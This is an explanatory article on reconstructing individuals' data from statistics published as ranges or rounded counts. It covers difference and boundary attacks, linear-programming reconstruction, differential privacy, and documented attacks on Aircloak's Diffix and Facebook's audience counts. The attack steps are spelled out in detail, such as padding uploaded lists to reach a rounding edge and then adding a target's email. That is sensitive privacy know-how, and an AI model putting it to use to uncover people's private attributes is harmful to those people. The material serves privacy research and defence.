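# Can individuals be reconstructed from statistics that AI systems release as ranges?

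## Aggregate statistics, ranges and the attacks on them

An aggregate statistic is a number computed over a group of records, such as a count, a share or a mean. Companies that build AI systems publish these numbers about their users and training data, for example how many people use a chatbot or what share of conversations concern health. They often round the figures, print them as ranges, or withhold those that cover very few people, partly to prevent anyone from tracing a figure back to a person. Statistical offices have worried about the same problem with census tables for decades. Computer scientists began developing a mathematical theory of it in 2003, when Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that someone can reconstruct nearly all of a database from enough sufficiently accurate answers about it.

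A range release is a statistic published as an interval or a rounded value instead of the exact number. Some writers call these statistics bucketed or banded. How well a range protects people depends heavily on what other facts an attacker can combine with it.

### Rounding, bands and suppression

Most of the statistics at issue are counts or are derived from counts. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025), a paper on attacks against small sets of published counts, defines a count by listing the permitted values of each attribute. A record is counted if all its attributes have permitted values. For example, a count of sales staff who discussed a medical topic in March restricts the team, topic and month, but allows any value for age and all other attributes.

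Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot and counts how many people on each team discussed a medical topic with it in March. It could publish the exact counts or coarsen them in any of three ways.

| Team | Exact count | Rounded to the nearest 10 | Fixed bands of 10 | Withheld below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 42 | 40 | 40–49 | 42 |
| Engineering | 117 | 120 | 110–119 | 117 |
| Finance | 28 | 30 | 20–29 | 28 |
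| Legal | 6 | 10 | 0–9 | withheld |
| All teams | 193 | 190 | 190–199 | 193 |

A rounded number is equivalent to a band, because anyone who knows the rounding rule can read the 40 for sales as "35 to 44". The bucket width, which is the number of whole numbers that one range covers, is 10 in both columns. A rounded percentage also corresponds to a range of counts, but the width of that range depends on the size of the group. If the sales team has 180 chatbot users and the company reports that 23 per cent of them discussed a medical topic, the count must be 41 or 42, because 40 would round to 22 per cent and 43 to 24. For a million users, the same percentage would cover about 10,000 possible counts.

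Suppression means withholding a statistic, usually because its group is smaller than some minimum size. A reader who knows that the minimum is 10 can read the blank for the legal team as "0 to 9". In this table the reader can also work out the exact count by subtraction, since 193 − 42 − 117 − 28 = 6. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the methods that European statistical offices use. Its chapter on counts, *Frequency tables*, gives the usual remedy, which is to withhold a second, harmless cell so that the subtraction no longer works, though this leaves more blanks in the table.

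Published totals can also weaken the protection that rounding gives. In a worked example in *Frequency tables*, three men and three women live in an area, and the office rounds every figure to the nearest 5. The number of men, the number of women and the total of six all become 5. A published 5 can stand for any count from 3 to 7. Two numbers that are each at least 3 and add up to at most 7 can only be 3 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 3, so the rounded total cuts the possible pairs from twenty-five to three. For this reason, the chapter advises against using ordinary rounding as a protection. It prefers controlled rounding, in which software picks rounded values that still add up, so the sums reveal nothing extra. Random rounding, which moves each count up or down to a neighbouring multiple by chance, is safer than ordinary rounding but less safe than controlled rounding, because an attacker can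 sometimes undo it.

(A table that sorts people into age groups and then counts each group exactly is not a range release in this sense. It describes people coarsely but counts them precisely, and the precise counting is what the next attack needs.)

### The difference attack

A difference attack compares two statistics whose groups differ by one person to learn that person's value. For example, if exactly 42 people on the sales team discussed a medical topic, and the count for the same team without Anna is 41, an attacker who sees both counts can infer that Anna discussed a medical topic.

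Both figures would have met a minimum group size of 10, or even of 40. *Frequency tables* states more generally that suppression does not protect against differencing. The second group can also be defined without naming Anna. If she is the only member of the sales staff based in Lisbon, "sales staff based outside Lisbon" excludes only her. Differencing can reveal a person even when nobody is targeting anyone. In an example from *Frequency tables*, one table counts six men who work under 20 hours a week and another table of the same area counts seven who work under 25, so together they reveal a single man who works between 20 and 24.

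In bands of ten, both figures about the sales team are reported as 40–49, so the attacker can no longer tell whether the second count equals the first or is one lower. The ranges still give away a little information. If Anna did not discuss a medical topic, the count for her colleagues could be any of the ten values from 40 to 49. If she did, it could be only one of the nine values from 40 to 48, because a count of 49 would push the full count to 50. An attacker who started at even odds and thought all those values equally likely would put the probability that she discussed one at 9 in 19, or about 47 per cent, which is close enough to even that the range hides her for practical purposes.

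It would not have done so if the counts had been 40 and 39, because they would have fallen in different ranges. In a boundary attack, an attacker tries to create that situation by bringing a count to the edge of a range, so that one more person changes the published answer.

### Four outcomes of an attack

People often say an attacker "de-anonymised" a dataset, which can mean several things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

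Re-identification attaches a real identity to a record, so the attacker needs a record to start with, normally a row from a file without names. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised in March 2025, recounts the best-known case. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched nameless medical records against the public voter roll by sex, postcode and date of birth, and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts. An aggregate has no rows to match, though a count of 1 comes close to being a row.

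Reconstruction means recovering all or many of the individual records from aggregate statistics. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, defines this precisely for a database in which the attacker knows everything about each person except one secret yes or no. The attack succeeds if it gets at most a tenth of the secrets wrong, whatever the secrets are. The one-tenth threshold is a convention, but the second condition excludes guesses that do well only because of what the secrets happen to be. Someone who guessed "no" for all 180 members of the sales team would be right about 138 of them, or 77 per cent, without using any statistics, but the same guess would be mostly wrong in a team where most people had discussed a medical topic.

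Attribute inference means learning one unknown fact about one known person, as the difference attack did with Anna. Mao and colleagues test for it with a game. A defender assigns everyone in the dataset a random value for the sensitive attribute and gives the attacker the resulting statistics, and the attacker guesses the target's value. Because the values are random, knowing how similar people tend to behave doesn't help the attacker, so if the attribute is yes-or-no, any success beyond a coin flip must come from the statistics. A perfect reconstruction would win this game for every target, but it is rarely possible in practice, and an attacker interested only in Anna doesn't need it.

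The remaining outcome is learning that someone is in the data, which researchers call tracing or membership inference. This can be harmful when the data are, for example, the patient records of an abortion clinic, as Dwork and colleagues point out. They also describe the case that made the problem famous. In 2008 Homer and colleagues compared one person's DNA with the published frequencies of genetic variants in a medical study and with the frequencies in the general population, and worked out whether that person had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, changed their rules on access to such statistics in response.

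Membership inference, which determines whether a person's record is in a dataset, is a more modest goal than reconstruction, and in some settings it is possible even though reconstruction is provably impossible. *SoK* (2025), a survey of reconstruction attacks on machine-learning models, points out that an attacker with a perfect membership test and a list of candidates containing every true record could reconstruct the data by testing the whole list. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that any membership test that is accurate enough on one specially constructed data distribution can be converted into a reconstruction attack. Both papers concern trained models, so they provide little evidence about how easily an attacker could get from membership inference to reconstruction with a handful of published counts.

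Some inferences about individuals resemble attacks but should not count as attacks. For example, a study that links smoking to cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who never took part in it. Dwork and colleagues exclude such cases because the inference does not depend on the person's own data, and because people collect statistics to find facts of this sort.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can ask

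Side information is whatever an attacker knows from sources other than the release. The attack on Anna required knowing that she works in sales and uses the chatbot. *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys*, official guidance from Britain's Government Analysis Function, uses the term "response knowledge" for knowing that a particular person is in a dataset. Mao and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker, who knows all of the target's other attributes, knows that nobody else in the data shares that combination, and has a set of similar records to practise on. That is a lot to assume of a stranger on the internet, but much less to assume of a colleague or sibling.

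Side information can also narrow a range directly. Suppose 40–49 members of a team are reported to have discussed a medical topic, and the staff directory lists 40 people on that team. Then the count must be 40, and every member discussed a medical topic. The attacker has learned a private fact about all 40 people without subtracting any figures or singling anyone out. *Frequency tables* calls this group attribute disclosure and describes it as a neglected risk.

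The risk also depends on how the attacker gets the statistics. In a fixed release, such as a census or a company report, the publisher chooses the statistics in advance and issues them once, so an attacker has to hope that two of the published groups happen to differ only by Anna. In an interactive system, people ask their own questions and can choose each one after seeing the last answer, so an attacker can request a statistic for Anna's team with her included and then without her. Capping the number of questions per account gives limited protection because several people can pool their answers. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat any group of colluding analysts as a single analyst.

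Near and Darais judge interactive releases harder to run safely, partly because the operator has to keep the raw data online and cannot know how many questions will come. The publisher of a fixed release can check every figure against the others before publication, but this does not guarantee privacy. Mao and colleagues conclude that aggregation alone fails to protect people even when the publisher releases fewer statistics than there are people in the data.

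### Differential privacy

No publisher can list what every possible attacker knows or will find out later. Differential privacy avoids this problem by leaving the attacker out of its definition. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* says that the algorithm's behaviour "hardly changes when a single individual joins or leaves the dataset".

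Formally, let *M* be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be any two datasets that differ only in the data of one individual. *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D_2) \in S]$$

The condition must also hold with *D*₁ and *D*₂ swapped. A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal and the result carries no information about anyone. One person's presence can make a result at most about 11 per cent more likely at ε = 0.1, at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most almost 150 times as likely at ε = 5, which is a weak limit.

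The guarantee of differential privacy holds even if an attacker has side information, and it holds under any further analysis of the output. But what it protects depends on what counts as "the data of one individual". Near and Darais imagine a customer who buys 610 of the 632 lattes that a coffee stand sells in a month. If the guarantee is defined for datasets that differ by a single sale, it hides any one purchase but not the customer's habit. A chatbot company that protected single conversations instead of whole users would likewise leave the habits of its heaviest users exposed.

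Fixed bands do not satisfy the definition of differential privacy. Suppose 40 members of the sales team discussed a medical topic and Anna is one of them. The company prints 40–49 with probability 1 if her data is included, and with probability 0 if it is not, because the count is then 39. The definition would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is false for every ε. If the counts with and without her were 42 and 41, the inequality would hold even with ε = 0. A band therefore hides Anna's presence completely at most counts but not at all at its edge, whereas differential privacy requires some protection at every count. A procedure can meet that requirement only by making its output partly random, usually by adding noise.

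### Published and leaked ranges

An attacker can treat a range as a constraint, such as that the true count is at least 40 and at most 49. Every attack described above searches for records that fit such constraints or exact numbers. The calculation does not depend on how the figures became public, so a range from a company's official report rules out the same possibilities as the same range from a leaked slide.

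A company can make sure that two figures it plans to publish use the same bands and the same groups, but no one does this for a leak. Say the company has published 40–49 for the sales team, and a leaked internal document gives the same count rounded to the nearest ten, as 40. The published band allows 40 to 49 and the rounded figure allows 35 to 44, so together they leave 40 to 44, half the original width. *Frequency tables* warns statistical offices against judging linked tables one at a time, since a cell that needs protection in one table needs it in all of them. An office cannot follow that advice for a table it never meant to release. Differential privacy does not solve this problem either. According to Near and Darais, a differentially private release keeps its own guarantee when other figures from the same data come out, but it does not reduce the risk from those figures.

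Leaked numbers are harder for an attacker to use because they may lack the definition that normally comes with a published statistic. A number on a leaked slide may cover a different month from the published statistic, or count accounts instead of people. An attacker who guesses wrong combines constraints on two different quantities and may become confident in a false count.

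## What the reconstruction theorem says about answers given as ranges

A single range rarely determines any fact about a person, because many different sets of records fit it. But an attacker who collects many ranges can rule out every set of records that conflicts with any of them. The danger depends on how much the remaining sets can differ from the true records. Dinur and Nissim analyzed this in 2003 for a very simple kind of database, and their argument applies to ranges with almost no change.

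Their database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The attacker names a subset of the people, and the operator replies with the number of 1s in it, give or take some maximum error. The error can come from added noise, from rounding or from a band. (A subset count is the simplest linear query, which is any question whose answer is a weighted sum over the records.)

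Few real systems let anyone define a group by listing names. Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, describe a version closer to practice. Their attacker already knows some harmless attributes of everyone and selects groups by conditions on those attributes, such as "sales staff outside Lisbon who joined before 2020". If no two people share the same known attributes, such conditions can select any subset, and the mathematics stays the same.

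### When every subset gets an answer

Suppose the operator answers a question about every possible subset, always in buckets of width *w*. The attacker writes down any database that fits all the answers. At least one exists, since the true database fits. The attacker's database differs from the true one in at most 2(*w* − 1) records.

The proof uses only two of the questions. It adapts one that Nikolov and Bannatyne (2017), in *Algorithms and Complexity in Private Data Analysis*, give for answers with bounded error:

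- Take the group of everyone whose true bit is 1. If the attacker has wrongly marked *a* of them as 0, the attacker's database gives a count that is lower than the true one by *a*. Both counts lie in the same bucket, and two whole numbers in a bucket of width *w* differ by at most *w* − 1. So *a* is at most *w* − 1.
- Take the group of everyone whose true bit is 0. The true count is zero, and the attacker's database gives *b*, the number of people wrongly marked as 1. These counts also share a bucket, so *b* is at most *w* − 1.

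The errors total at most 2(*w* − 1). The attacker doesn't know which two groups these are, so they have to ask about every group. With bands of 10, the attacker gets at most 18 people wrong, whether there are 1,000 people or a million.

The worst case occurs when very few people have a 1. If only nine do, every group gets the answer 0–9, and a database that gives the 1s to nine other people fits the answers just as well, despite having 18 errors. With ten or more 1s, fixed bands (0–9, 10–19 and so on) protect nobody from this attacker. Suppose a candidate database wrongly gives Anna a 0. The group made up of Anna and nine others with a 1 has a true count of 10, but the candidate gives at most 9, so the published band rules the candidate out. The same method rules out any candidate that wrongly gives someone a 1, leaving only the true database.

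Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues state that, in general, if answers are off by at most some fraction of *n*, the attacker gets at most four times that fraction of the people wrong. Answers accurate to within 5 per cent of the database size therefore let the attacker recover at least 80 per cent of the bits.

The attack needs an answer for every subset of the people in the data. There are 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 people. Needing so many answers is to some extent unavoidable when they are this inaccurate. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* shows this with an operator who discards a random half of the records and scales up the counts from the rest. The operator can answer a number of questions exponential in *n* to within 5 per cent, yet an attacker can't expect to get more than about three quarters of the bits right, because the bits in the discarded half can only be guessed. This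 does nothing to protect the people whose records were kept, so preventing reconstruction is a much weaker requirement than protecting privacy.

### Random groups and linear programming

Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs far fewer questions but more accurate answers. The attacker tosses a coin for each person to decide whether that person belongs to the group, asks for the count, and repeats this for some multiple of *n* groups. Each range then becomes a lower and an upper bound. If the operator reports 40–49 for a group *G*, and *x*ᵢ stands for the unknown bit of person *i*, the attacker writes

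$$40 \;\le\; \sum_{i \in G} x_i \;\le\; 49, \qquad 0 \le x_i \le 1.$$

The attacker uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of such inequalities, and then rounds each *x*ᵢ to 0 or 1. The search is fast because it allows fractions. Requiring whole numbers from the start (integer programming) can be much slower, though it is workable for small fixed tables such as those of a census.

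Random groups work because they tend to expose candidate databases with many errors. If a candidate is wrong about *m* people, half of them in each direction, about half of those people land in any given group and their errors partly cancel, so the candidate's count typically differs from the true count by about √*m*/2. A candidate wrong about 1,000 people is typically off by 16, and with bands of 10 most questions would expose it. A candidate wrong about 16 people is typically off by 2, and a band hides most differences that small. The number of errors that can go undetected therefore depends on the square of the band width. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues prove a formal version, in which an attacker gets at most some constant times *E*² people wrong if every answer is within *E* of the truth. This guarantee is useful only if *E*² is well below *n*, so *E* must be well below √*n*.

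In *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, Dwork and Yekhanin found a version whose constant is easy to work out. It needs exactly *n* questions, fixed in advance, when *n* is a power of two. With four people, the attacker asks for the count over all four and over each of the three pairs that include Anna. The sum of the three pair counts includes Anna three times and everyone else once, so subtracting the total and halving the result gives Anna's bit. Other combinations of the same four answers give the other three bits.

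In a large database, each person's estimate combines all *n* answers, and the errors in them largely average out. If no answer is off by more than *E*, the squared errors of the estimates add up to at most 4*E*², excluding one record whose estimate also includes the error in the total. Rounding gives the wrong bit only when an estimate is off by at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to that sum. Counting the excluded record, at most 16*E*² + 1 people's bits are therefore wrong. An attacker who takes the middle of each range has an error of at most (*w* − 1)/2 per answer, so the limit becomes 4(*w* − 1)² + 1.

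For bands of 10, that is 325 people, which is a poor guarantee in a database of 1,024, where it is nearly a third of the total, but only a quarter of one per cent of a database of 131,072. Dwork and Yekhanin's attack also takes very little computation, on the order of *n* log *n* steps, while the original linear program could take on the order of *n*⁵ log⁴ *n* in the worst case.

Whether a band counts as narrow or wide also depends on how its width compares with √*n*. Suppose half of 10,000 people have a 1 and the attacker forms groups by coin toss. The number of 1s in a group averages 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 × √*n*, or 35. Bands of 10 divide this spread into many pieces, so each answer gives some information about the people in the group. With bands of 1,000, nearly every group gets the answer 2,000–2,999, and the attacker learns almost nothing from asking again.

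That protection holds only while the attacker queries groups of about 5,000. For groups of 6,000, the counts centre on 3,000, which is the edge between two bands, so the answers split about evenly between them. An attacker who can choose the groups can therefore mount a boundary attack, as researchers did with Facebook's rounded audience sizes.

An attacker also needs counts for sufficiently varied groups. According to Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, tables that count people by combinations of a few attributes, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, are varied enough for reconstruction. Histograms, which sort everyone into separate categories and count each category once, are not. A company that publishes one breakdown of its users by topic therefore gives an attacker much less useful information than one that publishes every combination of topic, country, age and month.

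### Secrets that are numbers

The secret may also be a number, such as how many hours someone spent with a chatbot. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* extends the unlimited-question attack to whole numbers, and the same limit holds. If every answer is within *E* of the true value, the attacker's errors add up to at most 4*E* across the database.

Filmus, Moran and Nesterova (2026), in *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries*, settle how well anyone can do when the secrets can be any real numbers. They treat the whole database as one point in a space with *d* dimensions, one for each unknown number. An answer accurate to within δ confines the point to a strip of width 2δ, and the truth must lie where all the strips overlap. (They scale every question to the same length, since otherwise an attacker could shrink the error by multiplying the question by a large number.) Even with unlimited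 questions, the attacker can't guarantee a distance from the truth smaller than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{d+1}}\;\delta,$$

which is about 1.15δ for two unknown numbers and approaches 1.41δ for many. Getting close to this limit takes a number of questions exponential in *d*.

An attacker can often remove the leftover error in yes-or-no secrets by rounding to 0 or 1, but can't do this for secrets that are real numbers. However, Filmus and colleagues assume an opponent who sees each question and then picks the least helpful answer that the error allows. A publisher with fixed bands doesn't choose its answers this way, and the edges of those bands can reveal more than this limit suggests.

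### How much information fits through a range

The number of possible answers limits what any attack can recover. If each answer is one of *b* ranges, then *m* answers have at most *b*ᵐ possible outcomes. An attacker can name only one database for each outcome, so recovering any of the 2ⁿ possible databases requires *b*ᵐ to be at least 2ⁿ. Each answer carries at most log₂(*b*) bits. If an operator replies only "low", "medium" or "high", the limit is about 1.585 bits per answer, so recovering a million independent bits takes at least about 631,000 answers.

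An attacker who accepts errors in up to a tenth of the million bits still needs at least about 335,000 three-way answers. The minimum is much lower when the secrets are predictable. If the attacker knows that each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of a yes, the database contains only about 81,000 bits of uncertainty, and exact recovery requires at least about 51,000 answers.

In practice, answers carry less information than the maximum because some ranges come up more often than others. The table gives the figures for 10,000 people whose secrets are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, when the attacker asks about groups of 5,000 and the first range starts at zero.

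| Bucket width | Average information per answer | Fewest answers that could recover all 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact count) | 7.2 bits | about 1,400 |
| 10 | 3.9 bits | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 1.0 bit | about 9,600 |
| 1,000 | almost none | no practical number |

These are minimums, and a real attack would need more. Going from exact counts to bands of 10 less than doubles the minimum.

Engineers have studied the same problem with recovery as the goal. In *Semi-Quantitative Group Testing*, Emad and Milenkovic (2012) wanted to find carriers of a genetic disorder by pooling DNA samples, using equipment that shows only which of several ranges the number of carriers in a pool falls into. They design sets of pools whose ranges identify the carriers exactly. Most of their designs assume that carriers are rare, but one works for any number of carriers. Answering in ranges therefore does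 not by itself prevent perfect recovery. However, Emad and Milenkovic choose every pool to allow recovery and can put several doses of one person's sample into the same pool, while someone reading a company's report cannot choose the groups.

The counting limit applies to the average over all possible databases, so it doesn't protect any particular person. Suppose an operator answers "0–1", "2–3" or "4 or more", and reports "2–3" for a group of two. The count must be 2, so both people have a 1. This answer reveals two bits, more than the average of 1.585 bits that the limit allows for a three-way answer. If the two secrets are coin flips, the answer is "0–1" three times out of four and reveals only that the two people don't both have a 1. Averaged over both answers, the question yields about 0.8 bits.

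### The attack on Diffix

Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, tried reconstruction on a commercial product, Aircloak's Diffix. Diffix sat between an analyst and a private database and answered an unlimited number of counting questions, adding a little random noise to the answers. Aircloak advertised it as compliant with European data protection law. From December 2017 to May 2018, the company ran a bounty programme that offered up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

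Diffix already blocked the obvious approaches. It gave no answer when a count was very small, and part of its noise depended on which records a question covered, so an attacker couldn't average that part away by rephrasing the question. The noise also grew with every condition in a question, as Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*. This was the main obstacle to the linear-programming attack, because listing the members of a random group one by one takes one condition per person and would add enough noise to stop the attack.

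Cohen and Nissim needed groups that were close to random but could be described with only a condition or two. Their target was a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank, in which each client had a unique number. They multiplied the client number by a prime, raised the result to a fractional power such as 0.7, and included the client if one digit of the outcome met a simple test. Changing the prime, the power, the digit and the test gave them 3,500 different groups.

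They then asked, for each group, how many clients in a certain range of client numbers had loan status "C". The answers had noise with a standard deviation of 4. The first range held 73 clients, so the noise was about half of √*n*, although the theorem requires it to be well below √*n*. The linear program still recovered all 73 correctly. Cohen and Nissim repeated the attack on ranges with 110, 130 and 142 clients (looking for status "A" in the last) and again made no errors. In total, the attack covered 455 people.

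The attack succeeded despite so much noise because it had far more answers than unknowns. In simulations with 100 records and noise of the same size, average accuracy passed 95 per cent at 1,150 questions and 99 per cent at 2,050. With 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99 per cent when the noise's standard deviation reached 5 and below 95 per cent when it reached 7. Solving each linear program took less than four seconds on a laptop.

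The original attack required knowing the client numbers in advance, so Cohen and Nissim also simulated an attacker who had to find them. Of 100 possible numbers, 12 belonged to real clients. The attack found 11 of them and did not wrongly identify any of the other 88 as a client's.

Aircloak responded by forbidding mathematical functions on columns that mostly identify single users. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes how, in the next bounty round in 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman attacked a table of taxi rides, using the pick-up latitude in place of a client number. Diffix didn't treat latitude as identifying, because few of its values were unique across the whole table, but every value was different within a selection of about 450 rides. The attackers worked out, with over 95 per cent accuracy, whether each passenger had paid in cash or by card. They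 also attacked social security numbers digit by digit and got about 90 per cent of them entirely right. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions, which blocked this attack but not necessarily others.

It is less clear how far this applies to ranges. Bands of 14 produce rounding errors of about the same typical size as Diffix's noise, but the rounding isn't random. Diffix drew new noise for each new group, so the noise averaged out over thousands of questions. With 100 people, half of them with a 1, the counts for random groups have a standard deviation of only 3.5, so nearly all the answers would fall into the same two or three bands. In a database this small, attackers would probably learn less from the bands than from Diffix's noisy numbers, unless they chose groups with counts near the edge of a band. In a database of 10,000 people, the counts spread over many bands and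 the rounding errors look much more like noise.

Leaked figures may not measure quite what the attacker assumes, so Cohen and Nissim's choice of linear program matters for them too. If a program has strict upper and lower bounds, its solution must fit every range, so a single mismatched figure can leave it with no solution. When Cohen and Nissim set the bounds too tight for the actual noise, half of the runs in one setting found no database that fitted. For their main attack, they used a program that allows some misfit but minimizes the total. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an attacker can still reconstruct efficiently if a quarter of the answers are wildly wrong, provided that the others are accurate.

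### Does the fit have to be unique?

*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) says the theorem "sounded the death knell" for the methods that statistical agencies typically use. The theorem's best-known critics think this goes much too far. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, accept the mathematics but deny that it makes every database recoverable. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, adds that several databases, perhaps a very large number, may fit the same published figures. Because of this possibility, Muralidhar (2022) argues in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that anyone who claims to have identified people from a reconstruction should prove that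 it is the only one possible, or at least that most possible reconstructions attach the same names to the same records.

When the attacker has the answers that the theorem requires, a great many databases may fit them all, but this hardly matters because those databases are nearly identical. The proof for ranges doesn't assume a unique fit, and it applies to any two databases that fit all the answers, even if neither is the true one. Any two such databases therefore differ in at most 2(*w* − 1) records.

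When the attacker has only a few answers, the critics are right that the fitting databases can differ enormously, but some people may still be exposed. Suppose an operator uses bands of width 2 and reports "2–3" for a team of four (Anna, Ben, Carla and David) and "2–3" for Anna and Ben alone. Three databases fit these answers. Anna and Ben have a 1 in all three, while Carla has a 1 in one, David has a 1 in another, and neither does in the third. No one can reconstruct the whole team's records, but an attacker can still learn Anna's and Ben's. To check Anna's, the attacker searches for a fitting database in which she has a 0. If there is none, she must have a 1, because the true database is always among those that fit. This test applies Muralidhar's standard of agreement to one person at a time, and by that standard a release can expose two people and no one else.

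Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argue that the necessary error is tolerable. For a database of a million people, √*n* is 1,000, which is small beside a count of several hundred thousand, and they add that not every answer needs that much noise. This seems right for national totals, but an error of 1,000 would make counts for groups of a few hundred people useless. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* also puts the threshold for a slow, exhaustive attack at 51 per cent accurate answers, so a publisher who wants to rule out every attack of this kind has to make about half of the answers inaccurate.

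Their remaining objection is that the theorem covers only operators who compute answers from the true records and then blur the answers. If an operator alters the records first and computes everything from the altered copy, an attacker can reconstruct only the copy. Dinur and Nissim acknowledged this. Publishing ranges blurs the answers, so the theorem applies to it in full, but a company can also draw a random sample of conversations first and publish ranges about the sample. Even a perfect attack then recovers only the sample, although the people in it are as exposed as they would be without sampling.

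### Statistics that are not counts

Developers also publish error rates, regression results and other figures that don't look like sums over people. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith, 2012) showed that many of these can be rewritten as such sums if the secret is a yes or a no.

Suppose a classifier predicts from harmless attributes whether someone discussed a medical topic, and the attacker knows its prediction for each person. Count an error as 1 and a correct prediction as 0. Each person's error then equals their secret bit if the prediction is no, and 1 minus the bit if it is yes. The total number of errors is therefore a linear query with some weights of −1. Say the classifier predicts yes for 60 of 180 people, and the company gives its error rate as 10 per cent, rounded to a whole number. Only 18 errors round to 10 per cent, so the people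 with a 1 in the "yes" group outnumber those in the "no" group by exactly 42.

An attacker needs one more step to use a regression. Software fits a linear or logistic regression by finding the coefficients that minimize the total error, and at those coefficients the slope of the total error is zero. The slope is a sum over all the records and includes the secret bits, so each published coefficient gives the attacker a linear equation in those bits. If the company rounds its coefficients, the equation becomes a pair of bounds, as with a count.

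The attacks on these statistics also require many of them. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove that reconstruction works when the same kind of statistic is published for every set of attributes of a given small size. For error rates and similar fractions calculated from the secret attribute and each pair of other attributes, an attack on a database of 10,000 people would need on the order of 100 attributes, or nearly 5,000 pairs. For regressions, the number of attributes has to grow in proportion to the number of people. In both cases the error must be well below 1/√*n*, which for 10,000 people is one percentage point on a published rate.

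## Facebook's rounded audience sizes

The clearest documented case of rounded counts exposing individuals comes from Facebook's advertising system, though the first attack on that system used exact counts. In 2010 advertisers could choose their audience by age, sex, workplace, college, interests and other traits, and Facebook reported how many people had seen each advertisement. Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, used these reports to learn the age of a friend who had hidden her birthday from everyone. The friend was the only person at her workplace who had gone to a certain college. For a few cents, Korolova aimed five identical advertisements at women who fitted that description, one for each age from 33 to 37. Facebook displayed only the one for 35-year-olds, which was the friend's correct age. Korolova used the same method to infer the sexual orientation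 of a woman she was not friends with, who had shared it only with her own friends.

On July 13, 2010, Korolova told Facebook what she had found. A week later, the company began checking the estimated audience of each new advertisement and suggesting a broader one if the estimate was about 20 people or fewer. She doubted that this minimum would stop a determined attacker, who could create more than 20 fake accounts that matched everything they knew about the target. The audience would then be large enough, and the attacker could tell the fake accounts' views of the advertisement from the target's. Padding a group with records the attacker already knows about is also the first step of the boundary attack.

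Facebook gave advertisers estimates of how many people an ad could reach. In *Differential Privacy as a Response to the Reidentification Threat*, Klinefelter and Chin (2012) reverse-engineered these estimates and discussed them as an apparent use of differential privacy. Another team tested the estimates in 2017 and found only rounding.

### How Facebook rounded

By 2017 advertisers could also upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or other identifiers, and Facebook would find the matching accounts. It called the result a custom audience. Facebook did not reveal which people had matched, but it gave approximate counts. Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, in *Privacy Risks with Facebook’s PII-based Targeting*, worked out how it calculated three of them. (PII stands for personally identifying information.)

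| Statistic | Whom it counted | Rounding step |
|---|---|---|
| Potential reach | Matched people who used Facebook daily | 10 up to 1,000; 100 up to 10,000; 1,000 up to 100,000; 10,000 above that |
| Audience size | All matched accounts | 10 up to 100; 100 above that |
| Overlap of two audiences | Accounts in both | 5 per cent of the smaller audience |

The team collected the potential reach of more than 58,000 combinations of audiences and targeting attributes, and never saw a value below 20. When the researchers asked about the same audience 1,000 times in a row, they got the same number every time. Over several hours, a number occasionally changed a little as people became active or inactive. The researchers also uploaded 17 lists, each with one more voter than the last, and the reach rose from 30 to 40 to 50 without falling.

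A fixed rounding rule always gives the same output for the same count and never rounds a larger count to a lower value than a smaller one. An attacker who adds one record and sees the output change can therefore be fairly sure that the new record caused the change.

Facebook also recognized duplicates. When the team uploaded the email addresses and phone numbers of the same 50 people, Facebook reported an audience of 50, not 100. Advertisers wanted this to avoid counting a customer twice, but it made the counts depend on which phone number belonged to which email address.

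### Finding the edge

If Facebook rounds to the nearest 10, it reports 84 people as 80 and 85 people as 90. An attacker who sees 80 cannot tell whether the audience contains 84 people, but can add records until it does. Venkatadri and colleagues uploaded a series of lists, each one record longer than the last, and watched for a change in the reported size. If one list gives 810 and the next gives 820, one more person is enough to raise the first list's reported size. The attacker then adds Anna's email address to the first list. The reported size rises to 820 if Anna is an active Facebook user and stays at 810 if she is not. The records used to build the lists can belong to anyone outside the group under attack, and the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina.

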